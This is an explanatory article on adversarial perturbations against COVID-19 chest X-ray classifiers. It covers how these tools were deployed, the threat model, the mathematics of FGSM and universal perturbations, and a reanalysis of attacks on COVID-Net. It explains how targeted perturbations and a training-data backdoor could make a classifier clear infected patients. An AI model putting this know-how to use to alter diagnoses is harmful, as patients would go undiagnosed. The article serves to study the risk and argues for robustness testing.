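# Adversarial attacks on AI tools that read chest X-rays for COVID-19: the risk to patients and the case for testing before use

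## Chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 and what an adversarial perturbation is

Chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 are programs that estimate from a digital chest X-ray whether a patient has the disease. Researchers and companies built many of them from early 2020 on, mostly as deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the network on labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Some of these tools reached clinical use.

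In December 2020, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto reported in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases from chest X-ray* that a barely visible change to an X-ray, called an adversarial perturbation, could make such a network label a healthy person as infected or an infected person as healthy. They warned that careless use of the networks could cause problems for public health and the economy. The danger to patients depends as much on how hospitals use the networks as on the networks themselves, because a wrong answer causes harm only if it changes what someone does.

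### Why X-rays

The standard test for COVID-19 is PCR (polymerase chain reaction), in which a laboratory copies the virus's genetic material from a nose or throat swab until there is enough to detect. In the spring of 2020, these tests were in short supply. Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues (2020) linked shortages of swab kits, laboratory supplies and machines to the unnoticed spread of the virus in *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a consensus statement for the Fleischner Society of chest imaging specialists.

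PCR was also slow. At the Oxford hospital where Tsakok, Shaw and colleagues (2020) collected the data for *Diagnostic accuracy of initial chest radiograph compared to SARS-CoV-2 PCR in patients*, the median PCR result arrived 27 hours after the swab, while the median X-ray report took 7 hours. PCR missed infections too. *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring* gives an estimated miss rate of 38% on the day symptoms begin and 20% three days later.

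X-ray machines, by contrast, were already standard hospital equipment. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), whose paper *COVID-Net* introduced one of the first openly published classifiers for the disease, argued that doctors could take an X-ray while waiting for the PCR result, or rely on it where no test was available. Many hospitals in poorer countries could not afford CT scanners, which build a detailed cross-section of the body from many X-ray measurements. A portable X-ray unit could also go to the patient's isolation room. The American College of Radiology, or ACR (2020), warned that a fixed X-ray or CT room might have to stand empty for about an hour after an infected patient, whereas staff could wipe down a portable unit.

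The signs of COVID-19 on an X-ray are subtle, and Wang and colleagues named the need for expert radiologists to interpret the images as one of the biggest bottlenecks. Siddiqi and Javaid (2024), in *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, describe the shortage of radiologists as especially serious in developing countries.

The evidence on how much expertise this takes is mixed. In Oxford, general radiologists and trainees who had taken a short course did about as well as chest specialists. But in *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, a study of 680 emergency patients, an expert correctly cleared 81.2% of the uninfected, while two residents reading together cleared only 57.9%. Software can be faster than even expert readers. The review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* includes one algorithm that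 read 300 images in 18 minutes, which took expert radiologists between two and a half and three and a half hours.

Professional bodies were less enthusiastic than the developers about using chest X-rays for COVID-19. The ACR held that a patient needed a viral test even when the X-ray looked like COVID-19, because influenza and other infections can look much the same. Rubin and colleagues advised against imaging people with mild symptoms unless they were at risk of getting worse, and noted that X-rays often miss early disease. They supported imaging for triage (sorting patients by urgency) when resources were short and the patient was moderately or severely ill and likely to have the virus. *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* estimates that up to 40% of infected patients have a normal X-ray, while *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*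 estimates that most do. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different patients, since hospitals see the sicker ones.

### From pixels to a result

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each possible class. COVID-Net, for example, has three classes: no infection, an infection other than COVID-19, and COVID-19. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct label for each image and gradually adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error.

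The software has to turn its scores into a result. The simplest rule is to report the class with the highest score. Alternatively, the software can report COVID-19 whenever the score for that class passes a chosen cut-off. Choosing a good cut-off is hard because the scores of infected and uninfected people overlap, so any cut-off misclassifies some people. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, the median score was 73.7% for infected patients and 53.85% for uninfected ones, but some infected patients scored as low as 0.9% and some uninfected ones as high as 96.8%.

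Descriptions of these errors usually start from a table of four counts. The table below comes from Tsakok and colleagues, who compared X-ray reports with PCR results for 344 patients. Radiologists read these X-rays, but the counting is the same for software.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray read as COVID-19 | 83 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) |
| X-ray not read as COVID-19 | 54 (false negatives) | 158 (true negatives) |
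| Total | 137 | 207 |

(The table printed in the paper has the 49 and the 54 the other way round, which cannot be right given its own totals and percentages.)

A false negative is an infected person the test reports as clear, and a false positive is an uninfected person it reports as infected. Sensitivity is the share of infected people the test flags, here 83 out of 137, or 61%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears, here 158 out of 207, or 76%. Both figures assume that the PCR results are correct. Since PCR misses some infections, a few of the 49 false positives may have had the disease, and Tsakok and colleagues caution that their specificity figure may therefore be too low. Other hospitals got quite different numbers. A meta-analysis cited in *Screening, Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests for COVID-19* found that chest X-ray had a sensitivity of between 57% and 89%, and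 gave false positives in 11% to 89% of uninfected patients.

In the same data, counting X-rays that the radiologists called "indeterminate" as positive too would catch seven more infected patients but wrongly flag thirteen more uninfected ones. Sensitivity would rise to 66% and specificity would fall to 70%. Changing the threshold in software also trades specificity for sensitivity, and one system in *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* had a specificity of 61% when its threshold was set for a sensitivity of 85%.

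### Small changes chosen to mislead

The errors described so far occur without anyone interfering. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone computes, or searches for, to make a model give a wrong output. Let $x$ be the image, $C(x)$ the class that the model assigns to it, and $\rho$ the change. The attacker looks for a $\rho$ such that $C(x+\rho)$ is wrong although $C(x)$ was right, while keeping the size of $\rho$ below some limit $\xi$. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. By that measure, the larger of the two limits that Hirano and colleagues used is less than five steps on a scale of 256 shades of grey.

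Finding such a change takes the same calculus as training. A developer computes how the loss responds to each parameter and moves the parameters so that it falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves the pixels so that it rises. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss:

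$$\rho = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, C(x))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x$ its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each pixel.

Shifts this small can change the score, even though X-rays already contain plenty of random noise, because computed shifts add up while random ones mostly cancel. Suppose, as a simplification, that the COVID-19 score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with every weight of size $w$, some positive and some negative. If the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the score the way they want, the score moves by $nw\epsilon$. If the directions are random, it typically moves by about $\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n \approx 50{,}000$, so the computed change moves the score about 224 times as far as noise of the same strength. Real networks behave roughly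 like weighted sums when the changes are small enough.

Hirano and colleagues compared computed patterns with random ones on two versions of COVID-Net. The computed patterns were universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), each a single fixed pattern designed to cause errors on most images when added to all of them. At the larger size limit, the computed patterns reached fooling rates (the share of images misclassified) of 85.7% to 87.4% on test images, while random patterns of the same size reached at most 22.1%.

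Unlike poor image quality, an adversarial perturbation does not make the X-ray look any worse. An image that is underexposed or blurred by the patient moving has lost information the reader needs, but a radiographer can often see the problem and take another.

A model can also fail on good, unaltered images when its patients differ from those it was trained on. Rubin and colleagues contrast Wuhan, where the authorities encouraged people to come in early and X-rays had little value, with New York, where people stayed at home until their symptoms were advanced, and X-rays were often abnormal by the time they arrived. A classifier trained on one of these groups might do badly on the other even without an attack. Researchers check for this weakness through external validation, testing the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. External validation will not find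 adversarial weaknesses unless the researchers also perturb the images.

Someone with access to the files could also swap in another patient's X-ray or paint signs of disease into a healthy lung. These cruder changes can deceive a radiologist as well as a program. An adversarial perturbation is meant to deceive only the program, and a radiologist who looks at the perturbed X-ray should reach the same diagnosis as before.

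### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

The claim that a model can be fooled means little unless it includes who could fool it and under what conditions. Security researchers set this out in a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want.

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, which the gradient formula above requires. Hirano and colleagues could do this because COVID-Net's developers had published its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. An attacker who can submit images repeatedly can estimate from the changing scores which alterations help. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different model whose parameters are available and hope that it also works on the target; researchers call this transfer.

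A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to force one chosen class. For a targeted attack, the formula uses the desired class in place of $C(x)$ and reverses the sign, so that the loss for that class falls. With three classes, a non-targeted attack on an infected patient's X-ray might only change the answer to another pneumonia, and the patient would still look ill. Someone who wants infected people sent home as healthy therefore needs a targeted attack that forces the "no infection" class.

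The attacks described so far alter an image when the model is used and leave the model itself unchanged. An attacker can instead corrupt the model during training. The best-known way is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image carries a chosen mark. For instance, the attacker might add X-rays of infected patients to the training data, each with a small bright square in one corner and labelled as healthy. The finished model may then label any X-ray with the square as healthy but still do well on ordinary test images, so testing on those images would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training data or the finished model file, and later a way to put the mark on an image.

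### The argument that patients were at risk

Hirano and colleagues went on from their experiments to consequences. False positives, they wrote, could distress patients and distort estimates of how many people had the disease. Targeted attacks could push the case count up or down, and so affect how far people kept their distance from one another. To get from there to the claim that the tools put patients in danger from attackers takes five premises:

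1. The tool's output influenced care.
2. Small perturbations can reverse that output.
3. Someone could get a perturbed image, or a corrupted model, into use.
4. Someone had a reason to do so.
5. The wrong result would survive clinical checks and do harm.

The policy conclusion is that developers and hospitals should test a tool's robustness before anyone uses it on patients. Robustness means how well the tool's correct answers hold up under adversarial perturbations. Hirano and colleagues called for this kind of evaluation in practical applications, and for defences.

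An attack can harm a patient only if all five premises are true of the same tool in the same place. Fooling a research model in a laboratory does not show that patients are in danger unless the commercial product their hospital relies on can be fooled too. The chance that several premises are all true is also lower than it feels. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the rest, all five would hold about 3% of the time.

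The case for testing before use doesn't require certainty, though. A robustness test is worth running if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, and if a tool is used on enough patients, even a 3% chance of serious harm could justify the expense.

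## Which tools reached patients and what their output decided

The argument's first premise is that the tools' output influenced care. Most classifiers in the research literature probably never did, because they never reached a hospital. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* (Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of tools for screening, triage and judging severity. The reviewers considered 51 of the tools feasible for poorer countries but found none validated there. COVID-Net, the network that Hirano and colleagues attacked, was also a research model, and none of the hospitals described below used it.

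That leaves a handful of tools with some record of clinical use. Much of this record comes from the companies' own blog posts and press releases, which are better evidence of how the companies meant a tool to fit into a hospital's routine than of how often it changed a decision.

### qXR in Mumbai and Bolton

The fullest account is of qXR, a product of the Indian company Qure.ai that already read chest X-rays for other conditions when the pandemic began. Qure.ai had trained it on 2.5 million images, according to the company's *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19*. The adapted version looked for signs that suggested COVID-19, such as cloudy patches near the outer edges of both lungs, and for signs that made it less likely, such as a cavity or fluid around the lung.

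*Smarter City* (Jayadas, Suresh and Rajan, 2020), an article on Qure.ai's website, describes how Mumbai's municipal government used the company's qXR software. Kasturba Hospital and HBT Trauma Center, two of the city's first testing centres, adopted it in March 2020, when their fever clinics had so many patients that they had to ration test kits. An X-ray technician used a phone app to photograph the film against a light box, and qXR returned a COVID-19 risk score that the attending doctors could see at once on a phone or computer.

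From the second half of June, vans carrying digital X-ray machines and qXR stood outside the city's quarantine centres. Doctors on site picked out people at high risk and sent them to the vans. Staff then asked them to isolate, take a PCR test or stay in quarantine, depending on their symptoms and X-ray. The programme also aimed to discharge people who had recovered, which freed beds for new arrivals. Jayadas and colleagues do not mention a radiologist at the clinics or the vans.

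Two large treatment centres in the city used qXR differently. At the 3,000-bed NESCO centre, every patient already had a confirmed infection, so qXR could not affect the diagnosis. Doctors used it to follow the disease from one X-ray to the next, and the centre's dean said the instant results helped them decide on treatment quickly. At SevenHills Hospital, qXR drafted a report for each X-ray, which the head radiologist, Bhujang Pai, reviewed and edited before releasing it to the patient. He had about 220 X-rays to review on a normal day and up to 300 on a busy one.

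In England, the Royal Bolton Hospital began using qXR in April 2020. Its lead radiologist, Rizwan Malik, had designed a trial of the software before the pandemic because patients often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their X-rays. According to AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage COVID-19 patients* (2020), he planned for the software to give an emergency doctor a first reading, with the specialist's fuller diagnosis to follow. *The impact of AI at The Royal Bolton NHS Hospital, UK* (2022), published by the software's maker, Qure.ai, calls the eventual use a "second read", which clinicians and radiologists used to check that they had missed no cases. The company's chief executive described it differently again, telling Health Innovation Manchester that the score would let doctors sort patients into high, medium and low priority.

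These descriptions are compatible, but they imply different amounts of influence for the software. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion can easily overrule it, but an emergency doctor who has to decide where to place a patient in the hours before the specialist's report may have little other information to use.

### XraySetu

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) built XraySetu with a start-up, Niramai, and a non-profit foundation, ARTPARK, in response to India's shortages of radiologists and timely tests. One of the project's members told NDTV that India had one radiologist for every million people. India's Department of Science & Technology noted in *A new AI-driven platform will facilitate early-COVID interventions over Whatsapp* that PCR results were taking more than a week in some cities. The idea for XraySetu grew out of a WhatsApp group in which doctors shared X-rays for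 the team to analyse.

Doctors used XraySetu by photographing a patient's X-ray and sending the picture over WhatsApp. In a ten-month pilot, the service returned a machine-generated report within minutes, according to IISc's *Diagnosing COVID-19 using Chest X-ray*. The results included a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas the software found suspicious, so that the doctor could check them. The doctor then decided what to do, usually without a radiologist, because the service was for doctors who had none.

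XraySetu's developers gave it a bigger role than Qure.ai gave qXR. The project's premise, stated in IISc's *AI-driven XraySetu for early-Covid interventions over WhatsApp*, was that X-rays are far easier to get than PCR tests, so a tool that reads them could stand in for PCR. But XraySetu operated on a small scale, producing about 1,200 reports by early June 2021, according to the Indian magazine Organiser (2021).

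### CAD4COVID-XRay and the Minnesota model

CAD4COVID-XRay reached more countries than XraySetu, but there is less evidence of how hospitals used it. The Dutch companies Thirona and Delft Imaging adapted it from CAD4TB, their program for finding tuberculosis, and launched it on 31 March 2020. By July they had made it available to more than 20 healthcare facilities in 15 countries, according to MPO's *Study shows AI software is comparable to radiologists in triaging suspected COVID-19* (2020). Some of those facilities may have used it on patients and others only tried it out. HealthExec reported that the companies offered it at launch for research, not diagnosis. In AuntMinnie's *Thirona unveils AI software for COVID-19 analysis*, the companies called PCR and CT the preferred options for diagnosis and suggested X-rays for places with few resources, where many countries already used them for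 triage before further tests.

Announcements from this period need careful reading. For example, the British company Behold.ai announced a pilot with an Indian radiology provider under the headline *World's largest deployment of a radiology-based AI diagnostic solution for COVID-19* (Imaging Technology News, 2020).

The clearest case of software running inside ordinary hospital systems comes from Minnesota. Sun, Peng and colleagues report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that they tested their own model in 12 hospitals. They built it into Epic, an electronic record system, as clinical decision support, according to AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*. Such software gives clinicians its answer and leaves the decision to them.

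### How often the deployed tools were right

An attack does the most damage when people have good reason to trust the tool, so the accuracy of these tools without an attack also matters. Studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

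| Setting | X-rays | Share with a positive PCR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4COVID-XRay, one Dutch emergency department, March–April 2020 | 454 | 49% | 0.81 |
| Minnesota model, 12 hospitals, in real time | 5,335 | 4.8% | 0.70 |
| CAD4COVID-XRay, four sites in Lesotho and South Africa, December 2020–August 2022 | 3,231 | 5.2% | 0.60 |

The Dutch figure comes from *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* (Murphy, Smits, Knoops and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected X-rays from people who had come to the emergency department with breathing problems. Six radiologists graded the same images on a four-point scale, from normal to pneumonia consistent with COVID-19, without seeing the PCR results or any clinical information. The scale let the researchers compare the radiologists with the software at several levels of strictness. When any abnormality counted as positive, the software correctly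 cleared more uninfected patients than any of the six readers did at the same sensitivity. One reader significantly outperformed the software when only the top grade counted.

This external validation was not fully independent. Three of the authors worked for Thirona and a fourth consulted for the company, although the other authors controlled the data. The radiologists also had less information than they would in practice, where they often know the patient's symptoms.

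The same software did much worse in Lesotho and South Africa, where Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues tested people who had come to local hospitals and a clinic with symptoms or after contact with a case. Most of the infected people had mild illness. A chest radiologist graded a subset of the images and found that 100 of the 153 readable X-rays from infected people were completely normal. Even when he counted any sign of pneumonia as positive, he identified only 30% of the infected people. The images contained few signs of disease for the software to detect, and retraining it could not have changed that.

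The pattern was similar in Minnesota, where the model coped with severe cases but missed infected patients with mild symptoms and little to see on the X-ray. Radiology Business reported the study's conclusion that the model was unfit for use as a standalone diagnostic tool. Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* reports an accuracy of 63.5%, significantly below that of radiologists reading the same kind of examination. The developers evaluated their own model, which if anything makes the poor result more believable.

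A positive result is also less reliable when fewer patients are infected. In the Dutch study, at a threshold that gave 75% sensitivity and 78% specificity, 77% of the patients the software flagged had the virus. If only 5% of the patients had been infected, roughly as in Minnesota, the same sensitivity and specificity would have meant that about 15% of flagged patients had it. A hospital with so few infected patients could use the software to decide whom to test next, but would be unwise to put anyone on a COVID-19 ward because of a positive result alone.

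### What WHO and the radiologists advised

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* on 11 June 2020. It suggested not using imaging to diagnose people without symptoms who had been in contact with a case. For people with symptoms, it suggested using imaging for diagnosis only when there was no PCR test, when the result was late, or when a first PCR test was negative but the doctor still strongly suspected COVID-19. Even then, the image was to be considered alongside clinical and laboratory data. WHO also suggested using imaging, again with other information, to help decide whether a patient with mild symptoms should go into hospital or go home.

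The evidence behind this was thin. Akl, Blazic and colleagues report in *Use of Chest Imaging in the Diagnosis and Management of COVID-19* that the guideline group found only three studies of how well chest X-rays diagnosed the disease in people with symptoms, with a median sensitivity of 64% and a median specificity of 82%. The group found no studies of whether imaging improved the choice between hospital and home. It therefore made every recommendation conditional, meaning that the balance of benefit and harm might differ from place to place.

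Radiologists' societies gave much the same advice as WHO. The ACR insisted on a viral test even when the X-ray looked like COVID-19, and the Fleischner Society supported imaging when resources were short. A later review, *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, likewise advises against routine screening by chest imaging where resources are plentiful.

In principle, this advice ruled out using a chest X-ray classifier as the only test in a well-equipped hospital, but it limited the tools much less in the places they were intended for. Kits were rationed in Mumbai and XraySetu was built because PCR was scarce or slow, and WHO gave the same reason, among others, for using imaging. Such conditions were common in 2020. The review *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics* reports that doctors in northern Italy used CT to sort patients while they waited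 for PCR results, and that doctors in Brazil had to use X-rays because they lacked tests and CT scanners.

The recommendations also did not specify who or what should read the image. Where a site had no radiologist, WHO suggested sending images to a radiologist elsewhere. Guy Frija, who chaired the guideline group, named artificial intelligence as an open research question in the Radiological Society of North America's report *WHO Issues Global Guidance for Chest Imaging in COVID-19*. By then the clinics in Mumbai and the hospital in Bolton had been using qXR for months.

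### After the shortage of tests

Rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins in a swab without a laboratory, removed much of the need for these tools. In the African study by Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues, the antigen test caught 65% of infections and cleared 98% of the uninfected. None of the software they tried came close to that specificity at the same sensitivity, even when it combined X-rays with blood tests. Lesotho dropped its requirement for PCR in late 2021 and relied on antigen tests instead.

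The companies had other uses for the underlying technology. CAD4COVID-XRay began as tuberculosis software, and one of the two trials that supplied the African data was mainly a test of CAD4TB, with COVID-19 added at the height of the pandemic. None of the accounts above describes use of the COVID-19 functions after 2022. The argument about patients therefore rests mainly on 2020 and 2021, when tests were scarce or slow and the software's output could be used in their place.

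### Where a manipulated result would have mattered most

The tools played three roles during that period. At SevenHills and, by Qure.ai's account, at Bolton, the software was a second reader. If a perturbation fooled it, the radiologist could still correct the report. A radiologist with 220 drafts to approve may come to trust them, so this protection was imperfect, but an attack would have had to escape a specialist's notice as well as fool the software.

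In Mumbai's fever clinics and vans, the software helped with triage before a PCR result. If it wrongly flagged a healthy person, that person would spend some time in isolation and use up a test kit, but the PCR result could correct the mistake. An infected person whom the software wrongly cleared might never get a PCR test, so the error could go undetected. The doctor's own examination remained as a safeguard, though it would have worked best for people who were visibly ill.

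None of these deployments formally used the software to screen patients without a person to check its results. XraySetu came closest, since its developers offered it as a substitute for PCR to doctors without a radiologist, in places where a laboratory result could take more than a week. A false positive or false negative there could have gone uncorrected for days. The doctor had a heatmap, but the same software produced it, and checking it against the X-ray required some of the skill that the service was meant to replace.

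So the first premise holds for a few tools in particular places, and most strongly where PCR was scarce or slow and no radiologist read the image. In those places a false negative would have been the hardest error to catch. It is much less certain how often a false negative would have changed what happened to a patient. Jayadas and colleagues say that qXR processed thousands of X-rays in Mumbai, but not how often a doctor acted differently because of its score.

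## How small changes to an X-ray reversed the models' diagnoses

The argument's second premise is that a small perturbation to an X-ray can reverse a tool's diagnosis. Researchers began testing this in spring 2020, mostly with the fast gradient sign method. Some computed a new perturbation for each X-ray, and others looked for a single one that would work on nearly all of them.

### The fast gradient sign method

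The method changes an image $x$ to $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the loss. To see where the formula comes from, let $g_i$ be the gradient at pixel $i$, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If each pixel moves by a small amount $\rho_i$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\sum_i g_i\,\rho_i$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full $\epsilon$, increasing where $g_i$ is positive and decreasing where it is negative. A pixel with a tiny gradient adds very little to the sum, but the method still changes it by the full $\epsilon$, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

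A made-up classifier shows how much these contributions can add up to. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability of COVID-19:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. An infected patient's X-ray gets a score of 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The attacker now moves each pixel by 0.009, a little over two grey levels out of 255, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. The score falls by

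$$50{,}176 \times 0.009 \times 0.01 \approx 4.5$$

to about −1.57, and the probability falls to about 0.17. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would now report the patient as clear.

If the changes were in random directions and the weights were roughly equal in size, the score would typically move by only $224 \times 0.009 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$, and the probability would still round to 0.95.

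The weight of 0.01 is invented to explain the mechanism, and experiments are needed to measure how fragile a particular network is. A real network is also not a weighted sum, so a gradient computed at the original image describes the network well only close to that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. PGD takes more computation and is usually the stronger attack.

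### One perturbation for many patients

In the made-up classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. A pattern computed from one patient's X-ray would therefore lower every patient's score by 4.5. In a real network the gradient differs from image to image, but if the gradients point in broadly similar directions, a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), can still work on most images.

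Hirano and colleagues built their UAPs gradually, starting from a pattern of zeros. Their algorithm goes through the training images in random order, adds the current pattern to each one and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the algorithm moves to the next image. Otherwise, it computes a small gradient step for that image and adds the step to the pattern, provided that this changes the answer. For a targeted UAP, the step has to produce the chosen class.

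After each addition, the algorithm brings the pattern back within the size limit. If the limit applies to single pixels, the algorithm clips any pixel in the pattern that exceeds it. The limit makes the problem hard, because a step that helps with one image can undo the pattern's effect on another. After 15 rounds, the pattern pushes many different images in the same direction.

Hirano and colleagues limited the changes to 1% or 2% of the size of an average image and measured size in two ways. The first was the largest pixel value, which averaged 237 in their data, so no pixel could change by more than 2.4 grey levels under the 1% limit or 4.7 under the 2% limit. The second was the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which allows larger changes to some pixels if the changes to others are smaller.

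An attacker with a UAP can prepare it in advance, without having seen the X-ray of the patient it will be used on.

### The attack on COVID-Net

On 1 May 2020, Hirano and colleagues downloaded the Small and Large versions of COVID-Net, along with COVIDx, the image collection that COVID-Net's developers had assembled from several public datasets.

| COVIDx images | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 | Total |
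|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,966 | 5,451 | 152 | 13,569 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 31 | 231 |

Without an attack, the Small version classified 92.6% of the test images correctly and the Large version 94.4%. The next table gives the results on the test images when the limit applied to each pixel separately. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of all test images that the model put in the chosen class.

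| | Small, 1% | Small, 2% | Large, 1% | Large, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, non-targeted UAP | 64.9% | 87.4% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Fooling rate, random noise of the same size | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Success rate, target "normal" | 64.9% | 96.1% | 56.7% | 93.9% |
| Success rate, target "pneumonia" | 61.9% | 98.3% | 53.2% | 98.3% |
| Success rate, target "COVID-19" | 84.0% | 100% | 92.2% | 100% |

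The results with the $L_2$ limit were similar, and the targeted UAPs at 2% strength succeeded on between 97.8% and 100% of the images.

### What a fooling rate of 87% means

At 2% strength, the attack made both versions of COVID-Net label nearly all the normal and pneumonia images as COVID-19, which explains the fooling rate of 87%. A model that labels every image as COVID-19 gets the 31 COVID-19 test images right and the other 200 wrong, an error rate of 86.6%. The attack had turned COVID-Net into a test with a sensitivity close to 100% and a specificity close to zero. It would have flagged thousands of healthy people as infected and missed very few who were.

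The different shares of COVID-19 images in the training and test sets also explain most of the gap between their fooling rates. At 2% strength, the rates on the training images were 97.4% and 98.5%, well above those on the test images. Only 1.1% of the training images show COVID-19, compared with 13.4% of the test images, so calling every training image COVID-19 would be wrong 98.9% of the time. The fooling rates would have differed even if the UAP had worked equally well on both sets. Hirano and colleagues instead attributed the gap to having computed the UAPs from the training images.

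Hirano and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of images that do not receive their true label, but their figures do not seem to fit that definition. One of their random patterns at 1% strength had a fooling rate of 0.4% against the Small version, which mislabelled 7.4% of the test images even without noise. Random noise is very unlikely to have corrected almost every error. The figures make sense if they are the share of images whose label changed, whether or not the original label was right. This would also explain why the fooling rates at 2% strength are identical for the two measures of size. Once every image is labelled COVID-19, the count depends only on how many images already had that label. The conclusion is the same under either definition, because both give about 87% for a model that labels every image COVID-19.

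The targeted success rates need a similar correction because they include images that already belonged to the target class. Of the 231 test images, 100 are normal, so an attack aimed at "normal" would score about 43% even if it had no effect. This is why random noise had a success rate of 35% to 46% for this target.

At 1% strength, false positives were easy to produce, but false negatives were much harder. The UAP aimed at "COVID-19" made the Small version flag about 80% of the normal and pneumonia images as COVID-19. With the UAP aimed at "normal", the model classified 150 images (64.9%) as normal, which matches the 100 normal images plus about half of the pneumonia images. Hirano and colleagues' breakdown by class confirms that almost all the COVID-19 images kept their correct label.

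At 2% strength, this protection was gone. The UAP aimed at "normal" failed on only nine images with the Small version, and Hirano and colleagues report that the model classified almost all the COVID-19 images as normal. It failed on 14 with the Large version. Even if all 14 were COVID-19 images, the model would still have classified 17 of the 31 infected patients as normal.

Making a model report an infected person as healthy, the error clinics would have found hardest to catch, took a stronger perturbation than causing a false alarm, but still less than five grey levels. An attacker would also have needed a targeted attack, because the non-targeted UAPs pushed diagnoses towards infection.

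All the evidence about false negatives comes from 31 images, so the percentages are imprecise. Each image counts for more than three percentage points. Even if none of the 31 diagnoses had changed at 1% strength, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The small sample matters less at 2% strength, where the effect was very large.

### Why the errors ran towards COVID-19

Hirano and colleagues offer two explanations for the flood of false positives, both connected with how rare COVID-19 images were in the training data.

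The first reason is that the algorithm searches for the pattern that changes the most answers. If it pushes every training image into the "normal" class, it can fool the model on at most 41% of them, because the other 59% are already normal. The limit is 60% for "pneumonia" and 98.9% for "COVID-19". The algorithm will therefore tend to push images into "COVID-19" if it can.

The second possible explanation is the way the model was trained. Only 152 of the 13,569 images showed COVID-19, so a network could reach 98.9% accuracy by never reporting the disease. To counteract this, the training loss gave more weight to errors on COVID-19 images. Hirano and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have made the model's COVID-19 decision more sensitive to pixel changes than its decisions on the other two classes.

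They did not test these explanations against each other, but their random controls provide a clue. With random noise at 1% strength, measured by the $L_2$ norm, the Small version labelled 12.1% of the test images as COVID-19, close to the true share. At 2%, it labelled 25.1% as COVID-19. The same increase in noise raised the Large version's share from 16.9% to 32.5%. Because this noise was random, the algorithm's search for a high fooling rate cannot explain the rise. Disturbing an image seems to have made the models themselves more likely to label it as COVID-19. The weighting could have caused this, as could a difference in the source material, for instance if the COVID-19 X-rays in the public collections were grainier than the rest.

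A model that classifies more X-rays as COVID-19 as the images get noisier may also do so without an attacker, when a clinic's X-ray machine is old or badly adjusted.

COVID-Net also seems to have been easier to fool than networks that classify ordinary photographs. According to Hirano and colleagues, UAPs against those networks need a strength of at least 5% to succeed more than 80% of the time, compared with 2% for COVID-Net. They suggest this is because chest X-rays look much more alike than ordinary photographs do. If the images lie close together, many of them also lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a small change is enough to move them across it. The large number of pixels may also contribute, for the reason the made-up classifier illustrates. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* cites separate experiments in which medical images also needed less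 noise than ordinary ones. The comparison with COVID-Net is loose, though, because the networks differed as well as the images.

A later experiment on CT scans produced errors in the same direction. Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, attacked their own classifier with the fast gradient sign method, and its accuracy on scans without COVID-19 fell from 80% to 0%. Their system had only two classes, so every mistake on an uninfected person's scan had to be a false positive. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether models in general tend to err towards a COVID-19 diagnosis. The classifier was also weak, averaging 76% accuracy before the attack.

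### VGG16, Inception-v3 and other systems

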